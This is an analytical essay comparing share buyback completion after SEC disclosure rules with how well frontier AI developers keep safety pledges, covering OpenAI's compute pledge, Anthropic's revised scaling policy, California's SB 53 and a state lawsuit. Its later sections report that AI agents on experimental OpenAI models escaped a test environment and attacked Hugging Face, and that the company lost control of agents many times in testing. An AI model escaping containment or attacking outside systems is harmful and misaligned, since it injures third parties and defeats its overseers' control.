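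The SEC changed its disclosure rules for share buybacks in 2003, after studies had shown that share prices often rose when companies announced buybacks they then barely carried out. Each quarterly and annual report must now give, for every month, the number of shares the company bought, the average price it paid, how many of the shares it bought under an announced program, and how much it may still buy. Footnotes describe the main terms of each program.

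Suppose a company announces a buyback of 10 million shares in early January and buys 500,000 by the end of March. Its next quarterly report will show the purchases and the 9.5 million shares remaining, so anyone can see that it has completed 5 percent. But the report may not appear until May, four months after the first purchases, and the company does not have to explain why it bought so little.

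### Higher completion rates after 2004

Simkovic tested the rule by using the new monthly figures to track 365 programs that US companies announced in 2004. After 20 months the companies had bought an average of 80.3 percent of the authorized amount, counting any that exceeded it as 100 percent. Stephens and Weisbach's programs from the 1980s had reached 62.6 percent at roughly the same age, with the same cap. Their better-known average of 74 to 82 percent covers three years. The table shows the percentage of companies in each group that had passed a given level of completion by then.

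| Portion of the announced buyback completed | Announced 1981–1990 | Announced 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 89 | 98 |
| More than 5% | 86 | 96 |
| More than 20% | 77 | 90 |
| More than 50% | 64 | 81 |
| All of it | 41 | 60 |

In the 2004 group, three in five companies had finished, up from two in five, and companies that had bought almost nothing were rare.

The comparison has no control group because the rule applied to all listed US companies at once. The two groups of programs are also at least 13 years apart, and companies' reasons for buying back shares changed a good deal in between.

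The older figures are estimates too. Stephens and Weisbach inferred purchases from the fall in shares outstanding, which tends to understate them, so part of the rise from 62.6 to 80.3 percent may come from better data. Simkovic replies that an unpublished study by Utpal Bhattacharya and Amy Dittmar found even lower completion, using a method that tends to overstate purchases. The study covered 2,297 companies that announced buybacks between 1985 and 1995. Within four years, 18 percent had bought nothing, and another 9 percent had dropped out of the database without buying anything. Completion had also fallen during those years, so a comparison group from just before the rule might have made the rise look larger.

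That reply is persuasive about the estimates but leaves a problem with the 2004 sample. Simkovic left out 91 announcements because reports were missing or lacked the required figures. A company that bought nothing has little to report, so these may include many of the programs that never started. If all 91 companies had bought nothing, the average for 2004 would be 80.3 × 365 / 456, or 64 percent, and almost the whole rise would disappear. If half had bought nothing and the others had bought as much as the rest of the sample, the average would be about 72 percent. The true figure is probably well above 64 percent, since mergers or late filing will explain some of the missing reports. Still, the rise could easily be half as large as it looks.

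Choubdaran Varnosfaderani's averages of 41 percent after one year and 51 percent after two are lower than the 2004 figures, probably because they leave out programs that companies had already finished. In Simkovic's data, companies had completed 69 percent on average after a year, and 40 percent of them had finished. Those that had not finished must have averaged (69 − 40) / 60, or about 48 percent. The same calculation gives 51 percent at 20 months. These results are close enough to the later averages to suggest that overall completion since 2004 has been higher than those averages imply, though 2004 was a good year for the economy and may not be typical.

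### Fewer announcements or more buying

Bonaimé (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior*, also found that completion rates rose significantly after the rule. But companies announced significantly fewer buybacks, and slightly smaller ones, so the higher completion rate doesn't necessarily mean they bought more shares.

In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each announce a buyback of 12 million shares. Half are serious and buy 90 percent of those shares, while the other half are bluffing and buy 10 percent, so the average completion rate is 50 percent. A new disclosure rule then makes bluffing less attractive. The table shows four ways the bluffers could respond, each of which raises the average to 60 percent.

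| Response of the 50 bluffing companies | Companies announcing | Shares announced (millions) | Shares bought (millions) | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 1,200 | 600 | 50% |
| 20 stop announcing | 80 | 960 | 576 | 60% |
| All 50 buy 30 percent instead of 10 | 100 | 1,200 | 720 | 60% |
| 10 stop announcing and the other 40 buy 22.5 percent | 90 | 1,080 | 648 | 60% |
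| All 50 announce 4 million shares and buy as many as before | 100 | 800 | 600 | 60% |

If some bluffers stop announcing, companies as a group buy slightly fewer shares than before, while if all the bluffers buy more, the total rises by a fifth. The completion rate cannot be used to tell these cases apart, but the number and size of the announcements can help. Bonaimé found that both fell, which suggests that companies became more careful about what they announced, though those still announcing may also have bought more.

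The distinction matters less to investors than to people who want companies to carry out the program, because investors benefit when empty announcements become rarer, whatever the reason. After adjusting for differences between companies, Bonaimé found that share prices rose more on buyback announcements after the rule, which is consistent with investors finding them more credible. The unadjusted gains were smaller than in the 1990s, possibly because the companies announcing buybacks after 2003 were of a kind whose announcements move prices less, such as frequent announcers. Bonaimé also warns that unrelated economic trends could have affected companies in the same period.

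Buying back shares can also help a company reach an analysts' forecast of earnings per share that it would otherwise miss. *Mandatory disclosures and opportunism* (2025) studied this use of buybacks with a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold when crossing it makes some action more likely but not certain. It found that after the 2003 rule, investors were better able to detect and discount buybacks meant to raise earnings per share, and companies made less use of them. The cuts in jobs, investment and research that had accompanied such buybacks shrank or disappeared.

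Comparing companies on either side of a threshold is more convincing than comparing averages over time, because those companies should be alike in most other ways. But this comparison measures whether companies stopped making purchases they should not have made, not whether they made the ones they had announced. The rule may well have reduced improper purchases and increased announced ones. If so, the change in total buyback spending would be a poor measure of its effect, because the two changes push spending in opposite directions.

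### Fried's case for disclosure before the purchase

The law professor Jesse Fried argued that reporting purchases after the fact leaves managers too much room to exploit other shareholders. *Informed Trading and False Signaling with Open Market Repurchases* (Fried, 2005) describes two ways they can do this. In false signaling, managers announce a buyback they do not intend to carry out and sell their own shares while the price is high. In a bargain repurchase, managers have the company buy shares they know are worth more than the market price.

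A bargain repurchase transfers money from the shareholders who sell to the ones who stay. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each, but they trade at $8. It spends $80 million on 10 million shares. The company is now worth $920 million, or $10.22 for each of the 90 million shares left. The remaining shareholders have gained the $20 million that the sellers gave up. If managers own 15 million of the remaining shares, they gain about $3.3 million without buying any stock. Fried estimated that managers owned 15 to 20 percent of the shares of the average company that bought back stock, and that they made as much as several billion dollars a year from these transfers.

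Fried thought the two practices supported each other. If every announcement led to purchases, investors would bid up the price at once and the company could not buy at a bargain. Unexecuted programs make announcements harder to interpret, so the price stays low when the company does want to buy. Simkovic compares this to bluffing in poker, where a player who sometimes bets on a weak hand wins more with a strong one.

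On this view, the 2003 rule reveals what companies did only afterward, so they can still profit from a misleading announcement, although investors will remember it. Fried proposed requiring companies to disclose the exact details of each buy order before a broker executes it, and barring them from canceling the order afterward. If investors suspected that the shares were underpriced, they would buy first and push the price up. Companies known for bargain repurchases would face larger price rises even when they bought for other reasons, and would in effect pay back some of their earlier gains. As bargains became rarer, empty announcements would also move the price much less.

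Under the proposal, only orders already disclosed would be binding, so a company could still leave its program unfinished, for example if it ran out of money. Investors would notice within days instead of months that a company was placing no orders.

The evidence that these abuses are common is weaker than Fried's argument implies. Simkovic points out that penalties for insider trading are heavy and that there is little direct evidence of managers enriching themselves by selling after false announcements. Research on US companies with suspicious-looking buybacks also found that only a limited number behaved this way. Bargain repurchases are more plausible, because managers can profit from them without selling shares.

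Faster reporting also does not guarantee that companies complete the buybacks they announce. British companies had to report purchases by the next trading day and Canadian companies every month, yet completion was low in both countries. Differences in how companies authorize buybacks may explain part of the low completion.

### The stricter rule of 2023

In December 2021 the SEC proposed that companies report their share buybacks on the next business day. They would also have had to disclose the reason for each program, how they decided how much to buy, and whether executives or directors had traded in the company's shares around the same time.

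Business groups objected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022), which represents American companies, wrote to the SEC that some companies buy shares on 250 days a year and would have to file 250 reports. It warned that investors might read too much into a day of smaller than usual purchases and that prices might become more volatile. The Chamber also thought the SEC had not shown a problem to solve. The SEC had relied on an analysis of 385 companies by one of its commissioners, Robert Jackson, which found that executives' sales of shares rose fivefold after buyback announcements. According to a reanalysis commissioned by the Chamber, 11 extreme observations out of more than 16,000 produced most of that increase, and the rest occurred because many companies bar executives from trading before an earnings report and then announce buybacks along with the earnings, when executives can make the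 sales they had postponed.

The Chamber had an interest in the result, but the point about timing is good, and the SEC's own staff had made it in 2020. That point does not address Fried's other concern, because managers who make a bargain repurchase keep their shares.

The final rule, which the SEC adopted in May 2023, was milder. Companies would have reported each day's purchases, but only once a quarter. They would still have had to disclose their reasons for buying back shares and the criteria they used to decide how much to buy. The Chamber and two Texas business groups sued, and in October 2023 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled that the SEC had acted arbitrarily. The SEC had claimed that it could not quantify much of the rule's economic effect, but the court found that it had not properly answered the Chamber's suggestions for how to do so. The court also found that the SEC had not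 shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a real problem, and so had not substantiated the benefit of exposing them. The judges rejected the argument that making companies state their reasons violated their freedom of speech.

The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct these defects. The SEC missed the deadline, and in December 2023 the court struck down the rule, leaving the 2003 requirements in force. The ruling concerned the quality of the SEC's analysis and does not prevent the SEC from adopting a similar rule with better evidence. Because of the ruling, no one could observe what companies would have done under the stricter rule.

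### Large investors and unfinished buybacks

Disclosure helps only if someone uses it, and large investors such as pension funds and mutual funds are well placed to do so because they have the staff to follow a company and enough shares to influence its managers. Westphal and Zajac controlled for institutional ownership in their 2001 study because they thought such investors might be more likely than others to check whether companies carried out their buybacks.

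They found instead that companies bought less of what they had announced when institutions owned more of their shares. The coefficient was −0.018 (standard error 0.008), and institutional ownership averaged 32 percent with a standard deviation of 21 points. A company with institutional ownership one standard deviation above average would buy about 0.4 percentage points less of its available shares each year, compared with the average of 9 percent. The effect is about as large as that of the chief executive's power.

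Westphal and Zajac suggest that institutional investors had pushed companies to adopt buybacks but cared mostly about the formal signs of good governance. Their stakes were also so large that selling was difficult, which committed them to the company financially and psychologically and may have made them easier to satisfy with an announcement.

Other explanations fit the figures about as well. Institutions may have pressed companies to announce larger programs. If one company announces a buyback of 10 percent of its shares under pressure, another voluntarily announces 5 percent, and both buy 3 percent, the first has completed 30 percent of its program and the second 60 percent. The study did not control for program size. Pressure may also have led reluctant companies to announce buybacks they would otherwise never have considered, and the correction for selection may not have removed all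 of this effect.

Institutional ownership is also a poor measure of scrutiny. The measure combined pension funds, which campaigned for changes in governance, with banks and mutual funds that may never have asked a company about its buyback. Many of those owners had commercial reasons not to annoy managers. The evidence for any effect is also weak, because the estimate falls to −0.010 (standard error 0.009) in the fullest version of the model. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen found the opposite pattern, with fewer institutional investors in companies that bought nothing in the year of their announcement. The safest conclusion is that high institutional ownership did not make US companies finish their buybacks.

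The German evidence helps to explain why. In Germany, more follow-through was associated with ownership by committed banks, which often sat on the supervisory board. An American fund with 2 percent of the shares had no such access.

### Inspectors and the record before the promise

Inspectors can see what firms do more directly than shareholders can. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to audit their own compliance with environmental law and report any violations they found. Short and Toffel asked which of these facilities went on to improve their compliance.

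Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators had been watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a history of poor compliance. The last two findings resemble the earlier evidence on late adopters of incentive plans and on companies with poor buyback records.

This is better evidence that scrutiny predicts implementation than the study of institutional ownership provides, because an inspection is direct scrutiny of a facility, while ownership only allows a guess about what the owners were doing. But the facilities were not inspected at random. Regulators may have visited large or prominent plants more often, and those plants may have been better able to carry out a commitment anyway. The regulators also had legal powers, so the study cannot show that outsiders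 without such powers would have the same effect.

### Advocates inside the organization

Sometimes people inside the organization close the gap. For *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-Communist country over many years. Under outside pressure, the agency had adopted a formal, rule-based budgeting method, but its managers still allocated money at their own discretion. To keep up the appearance of using the method, the agency hired younger people who understood it and whose training had taught them to believe in it. These employees disliked producing paperwork that had no effect. As they gained influence and the older managers lost it, the agency began to allocate money by the official method.

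Decoupling was therefore unstable in this case, because keeping up appearances required people who took the policy seriously. The result depended on those people being promoted to positions where they could make decisions. The compliance executive at the mining company in Crilly and colleagues' study never won over coworkers. Buybacks offer little opportunity for this kind of change, because a company doesn't need to hire anybody to announce one and then not carry it out.

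Making an organization follow its stated policies can cause conflict. Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school for *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had long accepted official accountability policies while letting teachers run their classrooms as they saw fit. A new principal began to enforce the policies and monitor teachers' work. Practice moved closer to policy, but teachers lost their sense of what good teaching was and organized against the principal. Hallett called the result turmoil. This fits Meyer and Rowan's account, in which decoupling policy from practice spares an organization this kind of conflict.

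Both are studies of single organizations, so they show how a gap can close but not how often that happens or what makes it likely. They do show that a policy can go unimplemented for years and then take effect once someone with authority wants it, which never happened with the unused incentive plans.

Inspection can also lead people to put on a performance for the inspector. In Duncan's study of state-mandated teacher evaluations, principals often let teachers put on a "dog and pony show" during formal observations, and sometimes helped them. Lessons followed district policy while the evaluator was in the room, but everyday teaching remained different. Duncan calls this *instantiated recoupling*, meaning that practice matches policy only when someone checks. The principals, who were responsible for the inspections, weakened them to protect teachers from stress.

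An evaluator who sees two lessons a year, on dates the teacher knows in advance, cannot tell whether those lessons were staged. Buyback reports are much harder to stage, because they cover every month and a company can improve its figures only by buying shares.

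## Which AI safety pledges can be shown to have been carried out

US companies must report their share buybacks month by month, but frontier AI developers do not have to file comparable records of their safety work. Outsiders rely on what the developers publish, what employees and regulators disclose, and what becomes public when something goes wrong. How much they can verify depends largely on what the company promised.

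### Four kinds of pledge

| What the company promises | Example | What an outsider needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| An amount by a date | A fifth of its computing power for safety research over four years | The amount spent and the total it is a share of |
| A publication | A safety framework, or a report on each new model | The document |
| An act if some condition arises | Pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold | Evidence that the condition arose, and of what the company then did |
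| A standing practice | Guarding models against theft, or letting outsiders test them | Repeated access to the company |

A pledge to publish is the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether the document exists, though it may contain very little. A company can keep a conditional pledge for years without doing anything if the condition never arises, and the company itself usually decides whether it has arisen. Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a company is following a standing practice until the practice fails.

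### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Among AI safety pledges, those that promise a set amount by a set date are most like a share buyback announcement. In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a new team for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. It said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

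OpenAI's promise is smaller than it sounds because it covers a fifth of only the computing power "secured to date" in July 2023. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 by 2027, the promised share would be 20 units, or 2 percent of the 2027 total.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." That month Fortune magazine, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and that the team had never come close to receiving 20 percent.

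OpenAI moved the research to other teams and does not appear to have published how much computing power it has used since. The four years end in July 2027, so the deadline has not passed. Judging by the reports, OpenAI was probably well behind when it dissolved the team. But it has grown so much since then that it could have met the literal promise with a small part of its present capacity. Nobody outside the company can calculate a completion rate, although two figures from OpenAI would be enough.

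### Sixteen companies and eight promises to the White House

The broadest count of AI pledges covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

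Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators. One commitment became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety team and whether it takes steps to protect children. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator described.

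Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of them. The whole team then settled the disagreements by discussion. About half of the final scores were positive, so random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The two researchers' initial agreement was therefore roughly midway between chance and perfect, which suggests that many of the promises were vague.

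The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, at 80 percent. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent. The table shows average scores for the companies grouped in two ways. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

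| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members | 10 | 40.7% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |

The results for early signatories and for Forum members are nearly the same finding, because the seven companies that signed first are the six Forum members and Inflection, a smaller developer. Inflection scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the companies that signed in September. Because it is the only early signatory outside the Forum, the data are not enough to tell whether signing early matters by itself. Forum members are also mostly large companies that train their own frontier models, and the commitments fit them better than they fit a company like Salesforce. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first signatories' business practices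 were already closer to the commitments.

Companies scored best on labeling AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92 percent. But half of the 16 make no models that produce images or sound, so most of them earned these points without doing anything. The eight that do averaged 84 percent, still the best result for any commitment.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a trained model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results, but only the lower figure is possible. The commitment has three indicators, each worth one point, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in all. The other five companies earned at most two points each, which makes at most 10 points, or 21 percent.

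A zero on the security commitment may be weak evidence of how secure a company is. The companies had promised public reports in only one of the eight commitments, so a company could have kept the others without publishing any proof. A company may also have good reason not to describe its defenses in detail, since that would help attackers. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no public evidence, either because the company did nothing or because it didn't report what it did.

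A point can also be weak evidence that a company carried out its pledge. All 16 companies got one for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined the same government consortium. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did things that worked against it.

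The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Every company in this study reported its models' capabilities, but doing so is also good advertising, so they might have done it without the pledge. Similarly, many executives already owned more stock than their companies' ownership guidelines required. The study is better evidence of which companies leave a public record than of which ones carry out their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report on what they did about each part of a commitment six months after making it.

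### The review of July 2026

On July 7, 2026, Iowa Public Radio carried an NPR story, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), about an outside review of the leading AI companies. The review was almost certainly the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), because Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same finding from the index that day. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, especially AI.

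Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France received failing grades.

The finding that made the news was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now made pausing depend on what competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost." In the same months, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each said they could support a pause in frontier development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would start or end the pause.

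The grades deserve some caution because the reviewers weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and their individual grades are confidential. Companies also gained credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organized. The finding about pauses is more solid because it doesn't depend on the grades, and anyone can check it by comparing a company's old policy with its new one.

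### Breaking a pledge and rewriting it

A company that promises to pause at a threshold breaks that promise if it crosses the threshold and carries on, but not if it deletes the promise first. The usual definition of decoupling does not cover the second case, because the company's policy and practice still match. The company avoids a gap by changing its policy, whereas recoupling closes a gap by changing the practice.

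Buyback researchers measure completion against the first announcement, so a company cannot improve its record by lowering the target. If a board authorizes buying back 10 million shares, later cuts the authorization to 2 million and buys 2 million, the company has completed 20 percent of what it announced, even though it completed 100 percent of the revised program.

The same rule would be too harsh on AI developers if it ignored their reasons for a change. The companies wrote their first frameworks for models that did not exist yet, and some of those rules were probably mistaken. A change made long before a rule would apply may reflect what the company has learned, while one made just before the rule would have constrained the company looks more like an attempt to avoid it.

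### Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set thresholds for dangerous abilities and matched each with a group of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research center GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept this promise, describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

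Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the strict safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't establish that it is high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, so it could not count on them to hold competitors to the same rules.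 Third, some safeguards may be impossible for any single company to put in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible."

In the policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses development to make its models safer while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but is likely enough to prepare for.

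Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, in which case it will match those measures before going on. "Highly capable" means roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress into one.

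Critics object that this makes the promise empty. The institute's reviewers urged Anthropic to reverse the change and "restore credibility of commitments." One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, said of the industry in general that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic's two conditions raise a more specific concern. No company has a clear lead and not every competitor is careful, so neither condition holds and Anthropic has not promised to delay. Yet this is the situation in which a pause would hurt the company most, and the one people had in mind when they welcomed the original pledge. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold.

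The difficulty does not seem to have been a surprise. Anthropic says it recognized when it wrote the first version of its policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to implement, and that it hoped governments would help by then. This resembles a firm announcing a share buyback that it knows it might not be able to afford.

On the other side, Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, before it applied, and gave its reasons. A company that meant to ignore the rule could have kept it on paper. The new version also contains pledges that outsiders can check more easily than a promise to pause:

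- a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the safeguards in place
- a public list of safety goals, against which Anthropic will grade its own progress
- a review by an outside party, about once a year, of whether it followed its own procedures

Anthropic replaced a strong conditional promise with several weaker ones that leave a record. The goals are not binding, and the company can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April 2 and July 8, 2026, as many versions as in the policy's first 20 months, counting the original. Anyone checking the company's conduct therefore needs to note which version applied at the time.

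### Thresholds that companies acted on

Some companies have acted on conditional pledges. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had promised for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic was not certain that its model had crossed the threshold and applied them as a precaution.

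This is the clearest case of a kept conditional pledge, but Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard eight days before the activation. The earlier version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats the company had to guard against. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the company no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing the model. Anthropic said that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right. Still, Anthropic met the revised standard in full but may not have met the original one.

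OpenAI acted on one of its thresholds in August 2026. According to *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, a personal blog post by Goryachev (2026), OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and moved the model into isolated testing. An August 10 news report republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) also describes a halt to some internal activities. Later that month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run of this kind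 was still on hold, while smaller runs, other research and customer products continued.

OpenAI released Astra in early September, less than four weeks after the first pause, and rated it "Critical." That rating allowed a release if the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI alone decided that they were. It is also hard to credit the framework alone for the slowdown, because OpenAI was already under heavy pressure to be careful after its experimental models broke out of a test environment in July and attacked another company. Even so, OpenAI slowed work that was valuable to it, which is more than most companies with unused incentive plans did.

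### Missing risk tiers and California's law

Since January 2026, California has made some of these promises enforceable. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to large developers, which have annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). They must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of how they assessed it for these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

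The law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. A developer can rewrite its rules but must follow the ones in force. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through."

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the accusation concerns the framework OpenAI published in May to comply with the law. The framework names four categories of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and sets out risk tiers from one to three. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the accompanying reports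 did not assign a tier in any category.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its safety work and the new document explains how that work fits the legal requirements. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework.

The accusation is stronger for loss of control than for harmful manipulation, cyberattacks or weapons. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable." It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks it can best handle by monitoring how people use its models. For cyberattacks and weapons, the assessments under the older framework cover much the same ground, so the tier label may be mostly what is missing. The Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control,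 so readers of the model reports could not tell what OpenAI had concluded. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory," but California's law counts a model that evades human control as a catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, and its reply does not make clear whether it did.

California does not appear to have brought a case under SB 53 over the missing tiers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the attorney general's office had responded to an earlier Midas Project complaint, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, with only a general statement that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Any penalty would be small. If a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million, or 0.6 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

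### Promises about testing and monitoring

Companies have a better record on outside testing than on most ongoing practices, partly because the testers can confirm that it happened. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models. The Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI first for risk assessment, in part for the range of outside testers it had worked with.

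Promises about what a company does inside its own systems are much harder to check, and OpenAI's were challenged in court after they apparently failed. In July 2026, AI agents running on its experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. California sued on November 16. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that the agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

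If the state's allegations are true, this is decoupling in the plain sense, but the state has not yet proved them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, who replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified and that OpenAI takes seriously.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The investigation behind the suit also shows how little outsiders can learn about an ongoing practice. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages about a few selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account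 is accurate, even a regulator with legal power to demand the records still lacked a full list of the failures four months after the attack.

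## Which predictors apply to frontier AI developers

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI developer is keeping a safety promise, so it would help to know in advance which developers are likely to keep their promises. Unexecuted buybacks were more common at companies with a powerful chief executive, ties to companies that had left their own programs unexecuted, or a poor record. Each predictor rests on an argument about why managers fell short, and that argument may not hold for safety programs. The argument about power, for example, depends on chief executives disliking the program they announced, but the founders of some AI companies were calling for safety rules before investors or governments were.

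### Five chief executives on one scale

The table applies Westphal and Zajac's four signs of a chief executive's power over the board to five developers, but uses control of the votes instead of directors' shareholdings. The entries for Google (which describe its parent company, Alphabet) and Meta reflect their boards in 2025. SpaceX took over xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in early 2026, and SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names Elon Musk as chief executive.

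| Developer and chief executive | Tenure compared with the board | Directors who joined after the chief executive took office | Also chairs the board? | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Longer than any outside director | All except his co-founder Daniela Amodei | No | Founders for three seats, a trust for four |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | Longer than nearly all | Nearly all | No | A nonprofit foundation |
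| Google, Sundar Pichai | Shorter than most | A minority | No | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Longer than all | All | Yes | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, Elon Musk | Longer than all | All | Yes | Musk |

Zuckerberg and Musk have the most power by these signs and Pichai the least, with Amodei and Altman in between. Their power can't be scored exactly, because Westphal and Zajac derived the weight of each sign from their own sample.

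Two of the signs work badly at founder-run companies. An independent chair can protect directors who disagree with the chief executive, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists the chair as Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president and the chief executive's sister. Directors' shareholdings are supposed to limit the chief executive, but at Meta and SpaceX the director with the most votes is the chief executive. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and two of the seven sit on the board.

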